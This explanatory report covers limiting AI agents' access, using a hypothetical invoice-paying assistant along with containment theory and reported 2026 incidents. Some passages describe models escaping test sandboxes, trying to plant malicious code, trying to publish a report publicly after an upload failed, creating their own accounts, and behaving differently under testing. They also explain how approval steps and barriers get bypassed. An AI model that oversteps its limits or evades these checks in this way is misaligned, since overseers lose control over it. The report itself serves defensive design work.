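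Setting C has all three properties, so under the rule it could not run unsupervised. But the rule would not stop an agent that reads only trusted input from deleting a live database by mistake. AISI's July agents might also have met the rule if their sandbox held nothing sensitive, even though one of them tried to plant malicious code in a public project. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. The rule also ignores the scale of an action, so it treats a $10 payment the same as a $10 million one.

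Because the rule applies to each session, a company might try to satisfy it by reading invoices in one session and paying them in another. This would not stop a fraudster from being paid if the first session copied the fraudster's account number into the second session's payment list.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, separates excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Suppose an assistant only has to summarise a user's mail. Its functionality is excessive if its mail tool can also send messages, its permissions are excessive if its login allows sending, and its autonomy is excessive if it can send a message without the user reviewing it. Correcting any one of these would stop a malicious email from making the assistant forward the inbox.

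OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command when the agent only needs to write a file. The connected system should check every request rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed.

These rules remove access that a task does not need, but leave dangerous access that it does need. In setting C, the agent would keep the payment tool, and a person would approve high-impact payments. OWASP regards limits on how often an agent can act as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it. That is reasonable for leaks, since one message can reveal everything. For payments, a cap on the total amount can be the most important limit, because it sets the maximum loss.

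Singapore's framework covers more than the other two. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An organisation assesses how severe a failure would be from factors such as sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they can be reversed, and how likely it is from factors such as autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts payments as irreversible. It prefers limits built into the software over written instructions.

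Under the framework, each organisation decides how much remaining risk to accept, so a careless one could follow the steps and still approve too much. The framework's risk factors do not include the model's capability, so the company's answers on them would stay the same if it replaced the model in setting C. However, organisations following the framework should define which changes trigger a review, and in one of its examples, a central team at PwC Singapore monitors for changes of model.

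Another example shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. The software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. It is not allowed to handle the other 10%, which include changes to permissions. Dayos lets the agent reset passwords without an engineer because it considers resets fully reversible, and only the person who made the request confirms the result. If that person is an impostor, resetting the password again does not undo the exposure of anything they have already read.

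### The cost of asking for approval

An agent with narrower access completes fewer tasks. In the AgentDojo tests, the drop in completed tasks ranged from about three percentage points to more than thirty, depending on the restriction. Requiring human approval also adds delay. If a bookkeeper took three minutes to check each of 50 payments a day, the checks would take two and a half hours, and payments would wait whenever the bookkeeper was away.

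People may also approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This figure by itself is weak evidence of careless approval, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

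Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default in its product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a bookkeeper handling the company's money. But even if a bookkeeper caught dangerous requests three times as often, more than half would get through.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, so an approval step that they can turn off does not reliably limit access.

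People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they have noticed a danger. Still, people may review an agent's work better if a company asks them for fewer, more substantial decisions.

The automated check can reduce the number of requests, but it makes mistakes too. It missed 12% of the synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

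IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer. Few rejections and quick answers may mean that nobody is reading the requests, or that the agent is reliable and the requests are simple. The company can find out which by occasionally planting a false payment request and recording whether the bookkeeper catches it.

### New permissions for setting C

To redesign setting C, the company can go through the inventory one entry at a time, removing access the task doesn't need and having outside software limit the rest. It can then look for harmful combinations of the remaining access and require a person's approval for anything that could still cause an unacceptable loss.

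The limits should come from the company's actual business. Suppose it pays 30 bills on a typical day. Of these, 28 are for less than $3,000 each, come from established suppliers and total about $20,000. The other two are larger or come from new suppliers. The company could then make these changes:

| Access in setting C | New rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole shared mailbox | Removed; the assistant reads a folder containing only invoices | Mail server |
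| Add entries to the live ledger | Limited to $3,000 per entry | Ledger software |
| Pay established suppliers up to $3,000 | Limited to $25,000 a day, and a bookkeeper approves the day's payments as one batch | Bank |
| Pay established suppliers more than $3,000 | The assistant prepares each payment and a bookkeeper approves it separately | Bank |
| Pay new suppliers or new account numbers | Removed; a bookkeeper makes these payments | Bank, using a supplier list the assistant cannot edit |
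| Write any text in a payment reference | Removed; the software inserts a purchase order number | Payment software |

The bookkeeper now reviews one batch and about two other payments a day, instead of up to 50 separate requests. The software can compare the batch with the company's purchase orders, which the assistant cannot edit, and highlight any differences.

The assistant still reads invoices from outsiders and has access to the live ledger, but it cannot pay anyone without a bookkeeper's approval. Even if the bookkeeper approves a batch without reading it, the money can go only to established suppliers, so the assistant cannot pay a fraudster who emails a new account number. An established supplier could still overcharge, and the bookkeeper would have to notice that the invoice did not match the purchase order.

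If the bookkeeper approved every batch without looking, and the company took two days to notice, the maximum loss from these payments would be:

$25,000 × 2 = $50,000

Under the old limits, the maximum was $1,000,000. Requiring approval would not have lowered it, because a bookkeeper who approved everything would have let the whole amount through. The larger payments need their own cap, since the $25,000 limit covers only the daily batch. The assistant could still make false ledger entries, so someone should check the ledger against the purchase orders before using it for a tax return.

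### What should trigger a new review

Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing access at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. For setting C, the company could write down the triggers and what to check for each:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, a higher limit or a new source of messages | The affected inventory entries and what they allow in combination |
| The bank or another supplier adds functions to its service | What the existing permissions now allow |
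| More users, or another agent that exchanges data with the assistant | Permissions and spending limits across all the agents |
| A new model with the same permissions | Mistakes on test invoices, and ways around the limits |
| New instructions or reference documents | The same tests as for a new model |
| A planted false request gets approved | The approval process, and the loss if approval fails |

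The company could easily miss a change of model, because nobody has to edit a permission. A provider may replace the model behind a service without the company doing anything, so the contract should require advance notice. The list includes new instructions because Sharkey and colleagues warn that changing them may justify repeating an audit.

Removing access can also change an agent's behaviour. In another case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped the attempt. The company should therefore try the change on a test copy before it closes the shared mailbox to the assistant, and see where the assistant looks for missing invoices.

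## Whether limits on access still protect as models improve

The new permissions for setting C are useful only if they still limit the risk after the next model upgrade. Long before companies connected language models to bank accounts, researchers were debating whether anyone could confine a highly capable AI. They mostly had in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the smartest people, so their arguments show what limits on access might have to withstand in the extreme case.

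### Why a perfectly sealed system is useless

Suppose developers built an AI inside a simulated world with no connection to the real one. To learn anything from it, they would have to observe it, and what they saw could influence what they did next. A useful system therefore has at least one channel to the outside world, through the people who observe it.

Those people can also decide to let the system out. A capable system that could talk to them might offer a cure for a disease in return for an internet connection. To prevent this, the developers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out, because a system that has read human writing can learn what persuades people. Language models do not meet that condition because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

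Partial confinement can still help. A weaker system may be unable to exploit the people watching it, so developers can study it in isolation and connect it to the world in stages. The argument implies that this protection shrinks as capability grows, but not how quickly.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that controlling an AI with even this very narrow channel was a considerable challenge. In a follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong warned that people could fall into traps, give in to manipulation or simply come to depend on the answers. Dependence can develop without any bad intent, as in setting A, where a bookkeeper who has received a year of correct drafts may stop checking them.

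The follow-up still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. The claim is reasonable if the model stays the same, because an agent with tools can usually answer questions too. It may not hold if a company installs a much stronger model or drops its other checks because an oracle seems safe.

### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), using a different argument, based on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

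The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
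4. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm checker can exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither found one nor proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether T would stop. A perfect harm checker would settle the question just by examining the combined program.

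Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, which requires a procedure that predicts harm. No such procedure can work for every possible program, and they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so this impossibility applies to a superintelligence too.

### Why the proof says little about a limited agent

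The proof rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but people can often answer the question for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, which are programs for a very simple computer that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case.

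Their definition of containment also requires the control to allow every harmless action, which most limits on access do not attempt. If the bank caps payments at $10,000, it will refuse a $12,000 payment even when the invoice is genuine. Its software only compares two numbers, so it does not have to predict what the model will do.

The proof also depends on access, because in step 2 the new program must be able to carry out a harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that a superintelligence can. If an agent had no harmful action available, directly or through other people, a checker could always answer "no harm" and be right. The same step treats T as harmless because it runs in isolation. The theorem is therefore an argument against leaving dangerous access in place and relying on a perfect prediction of when the agent will misuse it, not against removing the access.

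Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can mathematically verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence would need a full programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right about those problems, but an agent that pays invoices needs much less.

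They also point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof that the programs are safe. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but the mathematics cannot settle whether it would be. The mathematics rules out only a general guarantee of zero risk, which the company in setting C did not need.

### What each limit relies on

Alfonseca and colleagues summarise a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which limiting what a system can sense and do is called "boxing". Boxing includes limits that depend on very different things, so a more capable model does not weaken them all equally:

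| What the limit relies on | Example in setting C | What could defeat it | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that does not exist | The assistant has no login for the savings account | Someone creates a login, or the agent obtains one | Small if the authority really is absent |
| A software boundary | The bank rejects payments to unlisted suppliers | A flaw or a wrong setting | Weaker if the model finds flaws before the defenders do |
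| A human gatekeeper | A bookkeeper approves each batch | Deception, fatigue or too many requests | Weaker, but less so if the bookkeeper checks independent records |
| An instruction to the agent | "Ask before paying an unusual invoice" | The model misreads or ignores it, or follows someone else | Could go either way |

Removing an agent's authority usually protects best, because it leaves the agent nothing to misuse. However, an agent may be able to create authority for itself, as one of Anthropic's models did when it opened an account with a software registry. Removing authority also differs from a software boundary only in degree, because the bank's software still has to keep out an assistant that has no login for the savings account. Without the login, though, the assistant has much less software it can use to attack the account.

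The strength of a software boundary depends on how many separate pieces have to work. Suppose a barrier has k pieces, a flaw in any one of them is enough to let the agent out, and the model has an independent chance f of finding and using a flaw in each:

chance of getting out = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Chance of a usable flaw in each piece | Barrier with 1 piece | Barrier with 50 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
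| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a simple payment cap may still work after a model upgrade that makes a complicated sandbox unsafe. Placing one barrier inside another helps because the agent has to get through both. Two independent barriers that each fail 5% of the time would both fail only 0.25% of the time. Real barriers often share software or settings, so the benefit may be much smaller.

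Better models can also strengthen a software boundary if defenders use them to find and repair flaws first. Testers should tell the model to look for a way out and give it plenty of time. Simply watching it in a test environment is a poor way to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model that stays inside the boundary during a test may not do so later.

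People who approve an agent's actions become less reliable if a better model is more persuasive or sends them more requests. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command even though no model was trying to persuade them. When an agent makes payments, comparing each one with a purchase order helps, because a convincing explanation does not change the order.

Instructions protect only to the extent that the model follows them. A better model may understand them more accurately, which makes them worth writing, but they cannot reduce the maximum loss an agent's access allows.

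An assessor who looks only at the gap between overall capability and overall control can easily miss these differences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which uses that comparison, warns that a widening gap does not prove that safeguards are inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. If the company upgraded its model without changing the bank's cap, the gap would widen, but the cap would still stop the same payments.

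### Comparing the ranking with 2026

The incidents and tests of 2026 mostly fit this ranking. Instructions did not reliably keep GPT-6 Astra within the scope of AISI's simulation. A software boundary failed when OpenAI's agents left a test environment through an unknown flaw. Human review had mixed results. A real reviewer rejected malicious code in July, but simulated reviewers accepted it in September. The agents in that simulation harmed no real project because they had no connection to one.

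Anthropic treated its hacking tests as having no internet connection when they had one. An assessor who made the same mistake would have given the arrangement the highest rating in the ranking when it deserved the lowest.

This evidence is too limited to prove the ranking. As with the older accidents, the failures are better known than the cases where a limit held. The order can also change in individual cases. For example, a careful bookkeeper with independent records may be more reliable than a badly configured sandbox.

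### The pressure to widen access

Even a limit that no model can defeat will not help if people remove it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access makes an AI system less useful, and they expect this loss to grow as models improve. Companies will want more efficient operations, and governments will want a strategic advantage. In a race where the winner takes most of the benefit, a cautious organisation may feel forced to give its systems as much access as a careless one does. The rising share of action tools in downloads fits this prediction, though it does not show why developers chose them.

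A good record adds to the pressure to relax limits. If the assistant in setting C worked for a year without an incident, managers might reasonably ask why a bookkeeper still approves every batch. But 12 months without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the monthly chance of one was below about 22%, and only for the old model with the old limits. If the bookkeeper's checks prevented failures, the record is a reason to keep the checks.

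Access can also become hard to withdraw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual path to human disempowerment in which people hand over important decisions and then lose any realistic way to take them back. According to the paper, delegation alone does not cause this, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. On a much smaller scale, the company could switch off the assistant's payments at any time, but managers might hesitate during an emergency if nobody else remembered how to pay the suppliers. The company could guard against this by having staff process the invoices without the assistant one day a month.

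### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues think this pressure, combined with better models, will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an AI system is capable enough to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, and it either has the access it would need or could obtain it by itself. Society could reach this state because people grant too much access or because an AI system gets around its limits.

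A malfunction then triggers the loss of control. For Stix and colleagues, malfunctions include misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend, and "pure malfunction", which covers other unexpected failures. They illustrate pure malfunction with older OpenAI models that explained the word "distribute" when asked about one rare string of text. They argue that such failures would continue even if researchers solved misalignment.

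If no loss of control has happened yet, they call it "suspended". Every change to a system's model, access or use changes its risk, so they compare each deployment to a roll of the dice. They conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. This would at least cause great damage and be hard to contain, and at worst it would mean human extinction.

Much of Stix and colleagues' argument depends on the word "eventually". A constant 1% risk each year would add up to 63% over a century and approach certainty after that. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% forever. Stix and colleagues do not estimate any probabilities, so they have not ruled out a decline like this. Their conclusion holds only if the risk stays high enough for long enough, which depends on how quickly safeguards improve.

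The definition also assumes part of what the argument needs to show. By definition, a system in the state of vulnerability can cause a loss of control when it malfunctions. But most malfunctions, such as a wrong answer about a strange word, would not cause one. A dangerous malfunction would have to direct the system's abilities towards harmful access and continue despite attempts to stop it.

It is also hard to tell whether society has reached this state. The state includes access that a system could obtain, so assessors cannot detect it by listing current permissions. A long period without disaster could mean that society has not reached the state, or that a loss of control is "suspended". The concept is therefore more useful for warning about trends than for measurement.

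They also call it implausible that economic and strategic pressures will let society avoid the state, but still recommend trying, as the most robust response. Even an attempt that only delayed the state could still help, because people would have more time to improve safeguards. If avoidance fails, they recommend several layers of protection, including emergency plans, testing before deployment, monitoring and limits on what the system can affect.

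### Models that anyone can run

A developer that offers a model only through its own service can switch the model off or refuse to connect it to certain tools. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose what to connect it to and remove the developer's restrictions. Calls for leading developers to confine their models therefore don't affect copies that other people already have.

It therefore matters whether a limit applies to the agent's surroundings or to the thing at risk. A sandbox restricts only the agent inside it, and a criminal running an open-weight model has no reason to use one. The bank's cap protects the company's account from every agent that uses the payment service, no matter who runs the agent. The cap would still work if the company's own assistant ran on an open-weight model.

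As open-weight models improve, limits on access can do less to protect society as a whole. Companies can protect their own accounts and networks, but they cannot confine an attacker's agent, so more of the protection has to come from the systems that such agents might attack.

### How developers responded in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, where models practise tasks during development. In September, OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models. Both companies removed access rather than adding another instruction or filter. Removing access is the strongest limit in the ranking and works even before anyone understands the cause of a problem, but it also stops the useful work that depends on that access.

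Anthropic's pause shows that access matters before a company releases a model. A model in training may already be able to run code or reach a network, and nobody has yet tested the finished version. A permission review that begins at release would come too late to address those risks.

The pauses are also evidence that pressure does not always lead to wider access, since two leading competitors narrowed it when they judged the risk too high. However, each company could decide for itself when to resume. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra involved tool use, which suggests that OpenAI's restriction was temporary, at least for outside tests.

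On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety cases that include containment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because it concerns one system in one setting, it does not need the universal harm checker that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible.

For setting C, part of such a case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example |
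|---|---|
| Claim | The daily batch cannot send more than $25,000 a day, or pay anyone outside the supplier list |
| Evidence about the limit | The bank refused test payments that broke either rule |
| Evidence about ways around it | The current model, told to evade the limits in a test copy, failed in 300 independent attempts |
| When the case expires | The company changes the model, or the bank changes its payment service |

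If the test copy matched the real system, 300 failed attempts with no successes would show with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was below about 1%. That would not be reassuring if the assistant could make thousands of attempts. The case would then need another barrier, or an alarm that stopped the assistant after the first few attempts.

A safety case can also give false confidence. Before discovering the open connection, Anthropic could have written a convincing case that its hacking tests were isolated. Someone who did not build the system should therefore test the case's claims directly, especially any claim that no connection exists.

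### Did the limits fail, or did people build them badly?

Many of the failures in 2026 had ordinary causes. Testers left an internet connection open, AISI gave newer models access that it had approved for weaker ones, and a configuration error widened the agents' starting access in Zero Energy. Engineers know how to prevent each of these mistakes. On this reading, the incidents are a reason to build and check limits properly, but they are little evidence of whether well-built limits can work.

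Two cases are harder to explain this way. In one, agents that OpenAI had meant to contain escaped through an unknown flaw. In Zero Energy, experts reportedly reviewed the network without finding the route that the Astra models later took. If better models keep finding such flaws faster than defenders can, careful engineering will delay failures but not prevent them.

A limit that failed because it was badly built is still a concern, since the organisations involved included leading AI developers, a specialist testing firm and a government institute. If they could not reliably keep a test environment closed, an ordinary company should not expect to do better with an equally complicated one, though it can with a simpler limit, such as a payment cap.

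The evidence so far favours the view that many of the limits were badly built, but much more strongly for simple limits than for complicated software boundaries. AISI's next version of Zero Energy should help distinguish between the two explanations. If new models still reach the research systems from outside after AISI corrects the configuration error, bad construction will be a less convincing explanation. If they succeed only from inside, their success will have depended on the access they started with.
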